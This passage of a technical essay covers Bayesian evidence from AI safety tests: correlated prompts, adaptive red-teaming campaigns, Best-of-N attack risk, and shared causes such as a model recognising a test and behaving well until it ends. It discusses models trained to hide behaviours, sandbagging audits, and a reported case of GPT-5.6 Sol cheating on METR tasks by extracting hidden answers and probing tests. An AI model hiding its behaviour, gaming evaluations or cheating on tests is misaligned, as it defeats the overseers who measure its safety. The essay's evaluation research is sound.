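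However, she understates her uncertainty. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to wrong models and found that the posterior still becomes approximately normal, but its width comes from the wrong model. In the running example, the design effect of 3.7 makes the true standard error √3.7 ≈ 1.92 times the one she calculates. Her nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 calculated standard errors to each side, which is only 1.02 true ones, so it contains the true rate about 69% of the time. Adding more families of ten narrows the interval but doesn't raise this percentage.

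For the benchmarks in Miller's study, the same calculation gives coverage of about 93% on RACE-H, 70% on MGSM and 48% on DROP. On DROP, a researcher who ignored the shared passages would report 95% intervals that miss the true value about half the time.

If an evaluator treats all prompts as independent, adding wordings to a fixed set of requests makes a nominal 95% interval less likely to contain the population rate. The table below shows how often the interval would contain that rate with 50 randomly chosen requests, using a normal approximation with ρ = 0.3.

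| Wordings per request | Prompts | Design effect | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 500 | 3.7 | 69% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 30.7 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 300.7 | 9% |

The posterior converges to the average failure rate of those 50 requests, which typically differs from a population rate of 5% by about 1.7 percentage points. A and B would eventually agree on this average, and could both be almost certain of a wrong population rate. Their agreement would show that the data had overwhelmed their priors, but not that their shared model was correct.

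### Tempering the likelihood

One fix is to keep the simple model but give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. This method is called tempering. The power prior applies the same discount to old results instead of new ones.

In the running example, setting η to 1/3.7, or 0.27, gives the same result as the effective-sample-size update described earlier. With many families and an accurate ρ, this setting widens the posterior enough to restore coverage to about 95%.

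The correct power depends on the design of the test. If the developer expands each family from ten wordings to 1,000 and the evaluator keeps η at 0.27, she will count 50,000 prompts as about 13,500 independent ones, although they are worth only about 167. She has to reduce η as the families grow. A single power also can't correct every estimate in a model with several unknowns, because dependence may affect some estimates more than others.

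Tempering also still assumes independence. It widens the posterior for the overall rate, but the model gives the next wording of a request about the same chance of failure whether or not the previous wording failed. An evaluator who knows the families can avoid this problem with a hierarchical model, so tempering is most useful when she has a rough estimate of the design effect and no detailed log. Tempering can't correct an unrepresentative choice of requests either.

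### Safety bounds with and without i.i.d. data

Bengio and colleagues use convergence results to design a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound among hypotheses that are still plausible. They prove one bound for i.i.d. data and another that doesn't need independence. Both require the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero.

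In the i.i.d. case, the evaluator multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, then selects the hypothesis with the largest product. After some finite number of samples, the true probability of harm never exceeds the probability under the selected hypothesis. The proof relies on the true hypothesis eventually becoming the most probable. It doesn't give the number of samples required, so an evaluator can't tell whether her test has enough.

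Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable, but it is unlikely to become very improbable. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its posterior never falls below δ times its prior during the test. This is because, under the true hypothesis, the inverse of its posterior does not increase on average.

The evaluator can therefore keep a set of credible hypotheses and use the highest probability of harm among them as an upper bound. A hypothesis stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. If α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

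Suppose the undecided evaluator, who gives equal odds to failure rates of 10% and 1%, sees only clean, independent results and sets δ to 5%, so α must be just below 2.5%. The i.i.d. rule lowers its bound from 10% to 1% after 25 clean results, which a weak system would produce with probability 7%. The other rule does so after 39, which a weak system would produce with probability 1.6%.

If later prompts repeat the first 20 with "please" added, and her hypotheses account for this, her probability of a weak system stays at 13%. The bound under the second rule therefore stays at 10% however many copies she runs. Bengio and colleagues construct a similar case in which only the first observation distinguishes the hypotheses, so the posterior never recovers if that observation is misleading. They use it to show that their limit on how far the posterior can fall is tight.

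The second rule allows for dependence, but at least one of the evaluator's hypotheses must describe that dependence correctly. If they all treat dependent paraphrases as independent, none of them is true and neither guarantee applies.

The more general bound can also be very cautious. In simulations, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, a small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, while an α close to 1 rarely blocked anything and led to frequent explosions. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average probability of harm across the posterior, and was sometimes worse in both reward and safety. The i.i.d. rule was about as cautious as the general rule with a small α, but the data were not i.i.d., so its guarantee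 did not apply.

### Whether certainty of convergence is justified

In 2013, the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He said they require an evaluator to be certain in advance that she will reach the truth, which rules out reasonable modesty about her own methods. He pointed out that for many questions about infinite streams of data, an open-minded Bayesian fails to converge to the truth on a topologically "typical" set of streams, yet must give that set probability zero.

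Defenders of the theorems reply that topological typicality is a poor guide to what will happen. In a topologically typical stream of passes and failures, the running failure rate keeps swinging between values near 0% and near 100%. An evaluator who expected such streams would have to give up on a stable failure rate, and with it most reasons for running a test. This reply weakens Belot's measure of how common failure to converge is, but it doesn't explain why a Bayesian should have to give such failure zero probability.

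Adam Elga argued that an evaluator doesn't have to be certain she will eventually learn the truth. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their individual probabilities. De Finetti did not regard this rule as a requirement of rationality. Without it, an evaluator can obey the other rules of probability and still give a positive probability to never learning the truth.

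For example, suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance that a system never fails and a 50% chance that it fails exactly once in an endless sequence of prompts, with every position for the failure equally likely. Each position must then have probability zero, although together they have probability 50%, which violates countable additivity. Any finite run of clean results has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so her probability that the system never fails stays at 50% for as long as it keeps passing. She therefore knows before the test begins that if the system never fails, she will never become sure of it.

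Countable additivity rules out this prior. The probabilities of the positions would have to add up to 50%, so the chance that the failure still lies ahead would shrink towards zero as clean results accumulated. An evaluator who accepts countable additivity must therefore let clean results persuade her eventually, but her prior determines how long that takes.

Elga's reply creates a problem for anyone who uses merging of opinions to defend subjective priors, because Blackwell and Dubins also assumed countable additivity, and merging can fail without it. *Merging and testing opinions* therefore characterises the opinions for which merging does hold. A Bayesian who drops countable additivity can be modest, but she can't then rely on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to assure sceptics that shared data will bring evaluators' opinions together.

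## Counting the evidence from adaptive red teaming

The developer in the running example wrote all 500 prompts before running any of them. In adaptive red teaming, the tester reads each answer and uses it to write the next prompt. A campaign is one run of this process, from the first prompt until the tester finds a failure or gives up.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts and find no failure. An evaluator who counts the attempts as independent samples and compares failure rates of 10% and 1% would divide the odds on the higher rate by about 13,800. This update is far too large because the attempts are not independent. A tester who varies one idea 30 times may run into the same safeguard 30 times. The attempts are not identically distributed either, since the tester chooses attempt 90 based on the first 89 instead of drawing it from a fixed population of prompts.

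### The campaign as one trial

Kaur proposes counting the whole campaign as a single trial. The evidence then depends on q1, the probability that the procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0, the probability that it finds one in a safe system. q0 is rarely zero, because "safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, and such a system may still fail occasionally under pressure.

A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

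evidence from one clean campaign = |log₂[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]| bits

Independent campaigns add their bits together. Kaur works through two cases, with values chosen for illustration:

| q1 | q0 | Clean campaigns | Bits | Odds on an unsafe system divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |

Both procedures find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems, but five clean campaigns with the second provide less evidence than one with the first. The second procedure finds failures in safe systems almost as often as in unsafe ones, so its results barely distinguish the two. If it finds a failure, the odds that the system is unsafe rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.85, or 1.06, compared with 9 for the first procedure. This is why Kaur objects to judging red teaming by its attack success rate, which corresponds to q1 alone.

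A procedure that separates the two kinds of system well can be very efficient. An evaluator using a fixed benchmark to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 independent prompts, all without a failure, to get 3.17 bits of evidence.

### Measuring q1 and q0

An evaluator can't learn q1 from a clean campaign on the system she is testing, because she doesn't know whether there was anything to find. She needs a reference model known to have the flaw, on which the tester can run the same procedure many times. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

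In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 reference models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with basic tools and in 58.0% with the best set.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. With the basic tools, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If q0 were 5%, one clean run would divide the odds on the first behaviour by 15 and the odds on the second by only 1.3. Success also depended on how the reference model had acquired its flaw. The best tools succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written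 descriptions. On models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, those tools largely lost their advantage. A value of q1 from one reference model may therefore be badly wrong for a flaw that arose in another way. It will also be too high if the system under test recognises the test and the reference model does not.

Small reference tests add another source of error. If a procedure finds the flaw in nine of ten reference campaigns, an evaluator with a flat prior on its success rate should put the chance of success in the next campaign at 10/12, or 83%, rather than 90%. With q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign then divides the odds of a flaw by 5.4 instead of 9.

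All 56 models in the study had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't be used to estimate q0. That requires harmless models, which experts can misjudge. In a blinded exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers initially flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two flawed ones, though the researchers consider the sample too small to estimate error rates. When q0 is unknown, Kaur recommends using an upper bound, which gives a lower bound on the evidence from a clean campaign. For example, if q1 is 0.9 and q0 is at most 0.5, a clean campaign divides the odds by at least 5.

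### When adaptive choice does no harm

Counting a campaign as one trial avoids a serious error, but it also discards most of the log. Does the evaluator have to do this? Suppose she has a complete record of the campaign. Under either hypothesis, the probability of that record is a product with two factors for each attempt:

- the chance that the tester chose this prompt, given the log so far
- the chance of this result, given the prompt, the log so far and the hypothesis

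If the tester chose each prompt using only the log and possibly some randomness, the probability of each choice given the log is the same whether the system is safe or unsafe. These probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, so adaptive choice alone does not bias a Bayesian update.

Dependence affects the second factor. As with paraphrases, once a model has passed 50 variations of one request, a 51st pass may provide almost no evidence, while an attempt that tests something new may provide as much as an independent sample. So 100 attempts can provide much more evidence than one trial, and on average a full log is at least as informative as knowing only that a campaign found nothing. Kaur's method is still more practical when the evaluator can measure q1 and q0 but has no credible model of how each attempt depends on the others.

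An evaluator can't estimate the failure rate from the raw share of failures. Suppose a system fails half the time on one request out of ten and never on the other nine, so its average failure rate across the ten is 5%. A tester tries the requests in turn until one fails, then spends the rest of her 100 attempts on that request. About 43 of the attempts will fail. If the evaluator treats them as a random sample, he will estimate a failure rate of 43%. If he models each request separately, he will learn that the system often fails on one request and that he has little data on the others.

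### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

A tester's decision to stop is another adaptive choice. Suppose one tester plans 40 independent attempts and sees a single failure, on the last attempt. Another plans to continue until the first failure, which also occurs on attempt 40. In both cases, the result is 0.24 times as probable at a failure rate of 10% as at 1%, so an evaluator should divide the odds of 10% against 1% by about 4.

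This applies the likelihood principle, which states that, for a given model, the likelihood function contains all the evidence the data provide about an unknown quantity. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains intuitively that a stopping rule can make certain data more likely, but it does so equally under both hypotheses, so the ratio does not change.

Many frequentist statisticians reject the likelihood principle. Their p-values include results that could have occurred but didn't, and these depend on the stopping rule. If the failure rate is 10%, the chance of a result at least as favourable to the system is 8.0% for the tester who planned 40 attempts and 1.6% for the one who waited for a failure. At the usual 5% threshold, only the second tester could reject a 10% failure rate, although both saw the same results. Defenders of the principle find this absurd. Critics reply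 that a good method should limit how often an investigator reaches a misleading conclusion, which depends on what she would have done with other data. Allan Birnbaum, who derived the principle from two simpler ones in 1962, later abandoned it for this reason.

A limit on how often the evidence can mislead partly answers the critics' concern. If a tester stops as soon as the evidence favours a 1% failure rate over a 10% rate by a factor of ten, she has at most a 10% chance of reaching that point with a system that fails 10% of the time, however long she continues. This follows from the same argument that limited how far the posterior of a true hypothesis can fall.

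That answer requires a correct model, and it also depends on the evaluator's prior when she compares ranges of failure rates. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) discusses a simulation that generated 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses and stopped sampling once the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The final odds were accurate. Among data sets with odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as its rival.

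However, the simulation drew the unknown quantities from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can stop being reliable under optional stopping when the prior is a convenient default and the data come from one particular value of those quantities. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents her beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the prior must not depend on when the tester stopped. An evaluator who uses a flat Beta prior because it came with her software should therefore worry more about stopping rules than one who has thought about her prior.

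### What does bias the update

The argument for ignoring adaptive choice holds only if the log contains every attempt and everything that influenced the tester. Suppose again that an evaluator gives even odds to failure rates of 10% and 1%, and that attempts are independent. Missing information can mislead her toward either rate.

| What happened | What she concludes from the report | What she should conclude |
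|---|---|---|
| The tester ran five batches of 20 attempts and reported only the cleanest, which had no failures | 13% chance of the higher rate | 32% |
| The tester tried ten attacks 20 times each and reported only the best, which had at least two failures | 97% | 86% |
| The tester stopped after five passes because the fifth answer was nearly harmful, and recorded only the passes | 38% | 73% |

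In the first case, a system with a 10% failure rate has a 12% chance of passing a given batch but a 48% chance of passing at least one of five, so the report makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies. In the second, reporting the best attack makes the system look more dangerous than the evidence justifies. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 16% chance of failing two or more times on at least one of the ten attacks, compared with 1.7% for an attack chosen in advance. An evaluator can correct for the selection, as in the last column, only if she knows the selection rule and how many batches or attacks there were.

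The third case assumes that near misses, meaning answers that are almost harmful, make up 20% of responses at the higher failure rate and 2% at the lower. Four ordinary passes followed by a near miss multiply the odds on the higher rate by 2.7. If the tester reports only five passes, the evaluator multiplies the odds by 0.62 and so lowers them when the full results should raise them. If the tester had recorded the near miss, her decision to stop there would not have distorted the update.

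Selective counting also affects published comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had up to 392 responses per request, while the second had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%, so the difference may come more from the number of tries than from the attacks themselves. They point out that researchers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail.

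Automated red teaming makes detailed logs easier to keep. *CART* (2026) describes a system that records every call to a language model, links each finding to its prompt, response and grading rationale, and tracks how one attempt developed from another. In a check on 41 records, the system correctly distinguished the four that came from existing benchmarks from the 37 it had generated. This log lets an evaluator include every attempt within a run, but she still has to know whether the developer ran other campaigns and left them out.

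### Repeated attempts on one prompt

Attackers can also submit the same request many times. If each attempt on a given prompt succeeds independently with probability θ, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Putting the average success rate over all prompts into this formula gives the wrong answer if θ differs between prompts.

The table compares two sets of prompts with the same average failure rate of 1%. Every prompt in the first set has that rate. Rates in the second set follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, so most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often.

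| Attempts per prompt | Prompts broken at least once if all have a 1% rate | Prompts broken at least once if rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |

The attempts on one prompt form a family, and here their correlation ρ is only 0.09. Yet assuming that attempts succeed at the same rate on every prompt nearly triples the estimated share of prompts broken after 100 attempts. The weak prompts break early, and the remaining ones are much harder to break. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds the same effect in real data. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts for a single prompt or problem, but the average of that chance over many prompts or problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law.

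Treating each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate causes the opposite error. A prompt that fails once in 500 attempts on average has an 82% chance of passing all of its first 100. An evaluator who then estimates its failure rate as zero will expect no failures in 1,000 attempts, although the chance of at least one is 86%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid both errors with a method called SABER, presented in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They fit one Beta distribution to the success rates of all the prompts, using the beta-binomial likelihood described earlier for families. For large N, the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α is the first parameter of the Beta distribution. To extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000, they multiply the share still unbroken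 after 100 by (100/1,000)^α.

The evaluation of SABER used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the percentage of requests broken after 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which treated each request's observed rate as its true rate, had an error of 12.04 points and never overestimated the risk. The comparison supports pooling information across requests, but it doesn't measure the error from assuming that all requests share one rate.

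SABER also has limits as a tool for safety claims. In every combination, 1,000 attempts broke at least 72% of the requests, so the results provide little evidence about systems that almost never fail. The method assumes that attempts on a prompt are independent given its success rate, which an adaptive tester violates. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted distribution describes one set of requests under one procedure, and may change if either changes.

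The same variation affects q1, which depends on the number of attempts in a campaign. If some flaws are easy to find and others very hard, a campaign with ten times as many attempts may be only slightly more likely to find a randomly chosen flaw. A q1 measured with 1,000 attempts per campaign would still be too high for campaigns of 100.

### Two evaluators and three clean campaigns

Suppose a doubtful evaluator gives odds of 10 to 1 that a system has a flaw, and a confident one gives odds of 1 to 10. They agree that q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1. The first clean campaign divides both evaluators' odds by nine. The effect of a second and third clean campaign on the odds depends on how independent the campaigns are.

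Kaur counts a replication as independent if it starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. A new seed may not be enough to make runs independent. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their runs this way, but the same investigator found some behaviours far more often than others. If a system's flaw were equally likely to be the animal-welfare behaviour or the deference to users, there would be an 11% chance that five runs all missed it. An evaluator who used the average success rate and assumed independence would calculate 1%. The correlation between the results of two runs would be about 0.47.

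Campaigns by one team using shared methods can therefore be treated as a family. The table uses the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 for both safe and unsafe systems, which assumes that a team's false alarms are as correlated as its misses.

| Clean campaigns | Doubtful, independent campaigns | Confident, independent campaigns | Doubtful, one team | Confident, one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9.1% | 91% | 9.1% |
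| 1 | 53% | 1.1% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.12% | 39% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.014% | 32% | 0.46% |

After three independent campaigns with no flaw found, both evaluators think a flaw is unlikely, but if the same team runs all three, the doubtful evaluator still puts the probability at about one in three. The team's second clean campaign divides the odds of a flaw by only 1.7 and its third by 1.4, because if there is a flaw, the first campaign missed it, which already suggests that this team's methods are poor at finding it. Under this model, the team would need about 250 clean campaigns to match the evidence from three independent ones.

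The doubtful evaluator's conclusion is sensitive to even a small ρ. After three clean campaigns, her probability of a flaw is 1.4% if ρ is 0, 6.2% if ρ is 0.1, and 53% if ρ is 1, in which case the second and third campaigns only repeat the result of the first. She can't tell from three clean results which of these values is right, so she has to estimate ρ from repeated campaigns on several reference models with different flaws.

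## Allowing for a shared cause behind all the results

A shared cause is one unobserved fact that affects every sample, and correcting for related paraphrases or campaigns doesn't account for it. An unsafe model can pass 50,000 prompts as easily as 50 if the grader mistakes its harmful answers for harmless ones, or if the model recognises the test and behaves well until the test ends.

### The limit on a clean result

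Suppose a safe system always passes, while an unsafe one normally fails each sample independently with probability p. Let w be the probability that a shared cause makes an unsafe system pass every sample anyway. An unsafe system can then produce n clean results in two ways. With probability w the shared cause is present and a clean result is certain. With probability 1 − w it is absent, and the system passes by luck with probability (1 − p)^n. Adding the two gives:

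P(clean | unsafe) = w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

A safe system passes with probability 1, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of safety by 1 divided by this expression. As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/w but never exceeds it. The table uses w = 5% and p = 1%, and compares an optimist who starts with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe with a sceptic who starts with 80%.

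| Clean samples | Factor in favour of safety if w = 0 | Factor if w = 5% | Optimist's probability of "unsafe" | Sceptic's probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 13.5% | 71% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 9.0% | 61% |
| 500 | 152 | 17.8 | 1.4% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | just under 20 | 1.2% | 16.7% |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 1.2% | 16.7% |

At 50 samples the shared cause hardly matters, because an unsafe system could easily have passed by luck. By about 512 samples the factor is within 10% of its limit. The optimist and the sceptic always remain more than 15 percentage points apart on whether the system is safe, even though their predictions converge as both come to expect only clean results.

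A clean result also makes the shared cause more probable. Before the test, the sceptic gave a 4% probability to an unsafe system whose failures the test would hide. After 500 clean samples, that probability rises to 16%. If the system is unsafe, there is now an 89% chance that the shared cause explains its clean record.

Evaluators can also disagree about w. Suppose two of them both start with a 50% probability of "unsafe", but one puts w at 1% and the other at 20%. With unlimited clean samples, their probabilities of "unsafe" end at 1% and 17%, almost as far apart as those of the optimist and the sceptic. An evaluator who is unsure of w can use her average value for it, because the probability of a clean result rises linearly with w.

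Kaur argues that a single policy limits the information in all the results. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Here, even an evaluator who saw directly that the model had chosen to behave well could multiply the odds on safety by only 1/w.

### Doubting independence in software reliability

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem, since they often need long runs of tests without a single failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters. One is the failure rate x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The failure rate has to stay at x throughout the test, so:

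x = λx + (1 − x) × P(failure after a pass)

Solving this gives a probability of (1 − λ)x / (1 − x) for a failure after a pass. The system passes the first test with probability 1 − x and then has to avoid a failure n − 1 times:

P(clean) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When λ = x, the results are independent. When λ is larger than x, failures cluster together, and so do passes. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 0.7% chance of passing all of 500 tests if the results are independent, a 7.9% chance if λ is 50%, and a 60% chance if λ is 90%. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first one, so the system has a 99% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are.

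Few evaluators could defend a complete joint prior on x and λ. Salako and Zhao therefore apply conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier for self-driving cars. The evaluator gives a prior on the failure rate, a probability that successive results are positively correlated, and a probability that they are negatively correlated. She doesn't have to specify how strong the correlation is or how it relates to the failure rate.

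When a test finds no failures, the worst-case prior puts the positive correlation at λ = 1 and at failure rates above the evaluator's target, where a clean result is most misleading. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect.

In the example, the target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which was used in assessing the safety protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. Three assessors have the priors Beta(2, 20,000), Beta(1, 10,000) and Beta(0.1, 1,000). All three priors have a mean of 1 in 10,000, but the assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation.

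At first, each assessor's worst-case confidence stays close to the confidence she would have under independence. As clean tests accumulate, the confidence under independence approaches certainty, while the worst-case confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The two stay together longest for the assessor who was most confident at the start. For the Beta(1, 10,000) prior, Salako and Zhao's formula gives approximately these values:

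| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

Confidence levelled off in the 1/w calculation because that calculation assumed a safe system never fails. Here it falls, because under a Beta prior even a system that meets the target fails occasionally. A million passes in a row would therefore be surprising, and a hidden problem eventually becomes the better explanation.

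The same thing happens in the 1/w calculation if the safe system fails on 0.01% of samples. The factor in favour of safety peaks at about 18 after 750 clean samples and falls back to 1 after about 30,000. Further clean samples count against the system.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The worst-case prior depends on the number of tests, n. As n grows, it places the positive correlation at lower failure rates, closer to the target. But a Bayesian evaluator chooses her prior once, before the test. The falling curve therefore combines the worst answers of many evaluators with different priors, and no single evaluator would update along it.

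This objection doesn't remove the effect. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), requires only a partial prior on the failure rate. An assessor might say only that she is 75% confident the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. For the same target of 1 in 10,000, the same prior can then be the worst case for every number of clean tests, so one evaluator could hold it. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, her confidence rises from 75% to about 90% after 40,000 clean tests, then drops to 85% after 100,000 and to less than 0.1% after a million.

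A more serious weakness is that the worst-case prior assumes the shared cause hides failures only in systems that miss the target. That may suit a model that conceals its faults, but a broken grader would also hide the failures of an acceptable system. If the grader has a 5% chance of being broken whichever system it scores, the factor in favour of safety falls back towards 1 as the clean run gets longer, but never below 1. An extremely long clean run would then bring the evaluator back close to her prior, but would not make her less confident in the system than she was before the test.

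The model also links each result only to the one before it. In a fixed benchmark the order of the prompts is usually arbitrary, so an intermediate value of λ has no clear meaning. The extreme case, λ = 1, applies to AI tests more naturally because it doesn't depend on prompt order.

Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the two kinds of confidence agree much better if the prior allows for software with no faults at all. The companion paper gives an exact limit. If θ is the prior probability that the software is fault-free, b the target and φ the probability of positive correlation, worst-case confidence approaches:

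θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

With θ = 70% and φ = 5%, this is 93%, and clean tests never lower it. This is essentially the 1/w limit, where φ is the joint probability that the system is unsafe and the test does not reveal it. Salako and Zhao think simple reactor protection software could plausibly be fault-free, but not self-driving cars, because they rely on imperfect machine learning. Language models are more like self-driving cars in this respect.

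Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can matter when fault-free software is ruled out. In one example, 100,000 clean tests give 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.0047% if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% probability that they are positively correlated, the same tests give 99% confidence only in a failure rate below 10%, a limit about 2,000 times higher.

### When a failure is reassuring

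The companion paper also finds that a series of tests with a few failures can eventually give more confidence than a series with none. If the results were perfectly correlated, the system would either pass every test or fail every test. One failure among many passes rules out perfect correlation, and a long run of passes afterwards is then better explained by a low failure rate.

Suppose again that a safe system fails on 0.01% of samples and an unsafe one on 1%, and that an unsafe system has a 5% chance of hiding every failure. Ten thousand clean samples multiply the odds in favour of safety by only 7.4. If exactly one of the 10,000 samples fails, the evaluator can be practically certain that the system is safe, because the failure shows that no shared cause is hiding every failure, and an unsafe system would then have failed about 100 times.

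This depends on the shared cause hiding every failure. If a grader misses 99% of harmful answers, the unsafe system will also show about one failure in 10,000 samples, so the result will not distinguish the two systems.

In Salako and Zhao's calculations, each additional failure greatly increases the number of passes the assessor needs, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the failures are few and isolated, and her initial doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as her confidence in the engineering goal, her worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how many tests follow.

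### Agreeing on the results but not on their meaning

In these examples the evaluators at least agreed on how a safe and an unsafe system would behave without the shared cause. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that a very small amount of uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave observers in large disagreement even after infinitely many signals.

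Liang works through their simplest example, which can be adapted to an AI test. Suppose an automated monitor flags a share γ of a system's answers as suspicious if the system is unsafe and a share 1 − γ if it is safe. Evaluator E thinks γ is about 80%, and evaluator F thinks it is about 65%. Each puts 99% of her probability within one percentage point of her own figure and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all values from 0 to 100%.

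After a very long test, the monitor has flagged 80% of the answers. Either the system is unsafe and γ is 80%, or it is safe and γ is 20%. E's prior density is 49.51 at 80% and 0.01 at 20%, so she multiplies the odds on "unsafe" by about 4,950. F had considered both values equally improbable, so her odds don't change. If she began with a 20% probability that the system was unsafe, it stays at 20%. More answers wouldn't change either evaluator's odds, because both already know the long-run share of flagged answers.

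Before the test, each evaluator was at least 99% sure that she would learn the truth or come very close to it, and equally sure that the other would learn nothing. They will still agree about how often the monitor will flag answers, which is all that Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem guarantees.

Their main theorem is more general. For any model in which the observers are certain what the signals mean, adding some arbitrarily slight uncertainty about that meaning keeps their final beliefs a fixed distance apart. This can happen even if both observers consider the same frequencies most likely, because their final beliefs depend on how much probability they give to unlikely frequencies.

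The theorem applies only to some kinds of slight uncertainty. In the paper's main example, disagreement lasts if the probability of unlikely frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. An evaluator will rarely know which case describes her own beliefs about a grader. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is small enough, beliefs come close together for a long period before they separate. The lasting disagreement may therefore appear only in tests far larger than anyone runs.

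However, their examples show why more of the same evidence can reasonably persuade people less. Nuclear residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest faulty measurements. Similarly, an evaluator should start to doubt a grader that marks every answer from an apparently harmless model as dangerous.

She can do this more easily if she sees the individual results. In *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2024), people act one after another, each using a private signal and the earlier people's choices. An outsider who saw the signals would eventually find out whether they carried any information. An outsider who saw only the choices might never find out, because people tend to follow a consensus that would look the same whether or not the signals were informative. A regulator who sees only a series of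 decisions to release models faces a similar difficulty.

### Shared causes in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one scoring decision affected the whole result. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. On one it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and on others it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

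| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

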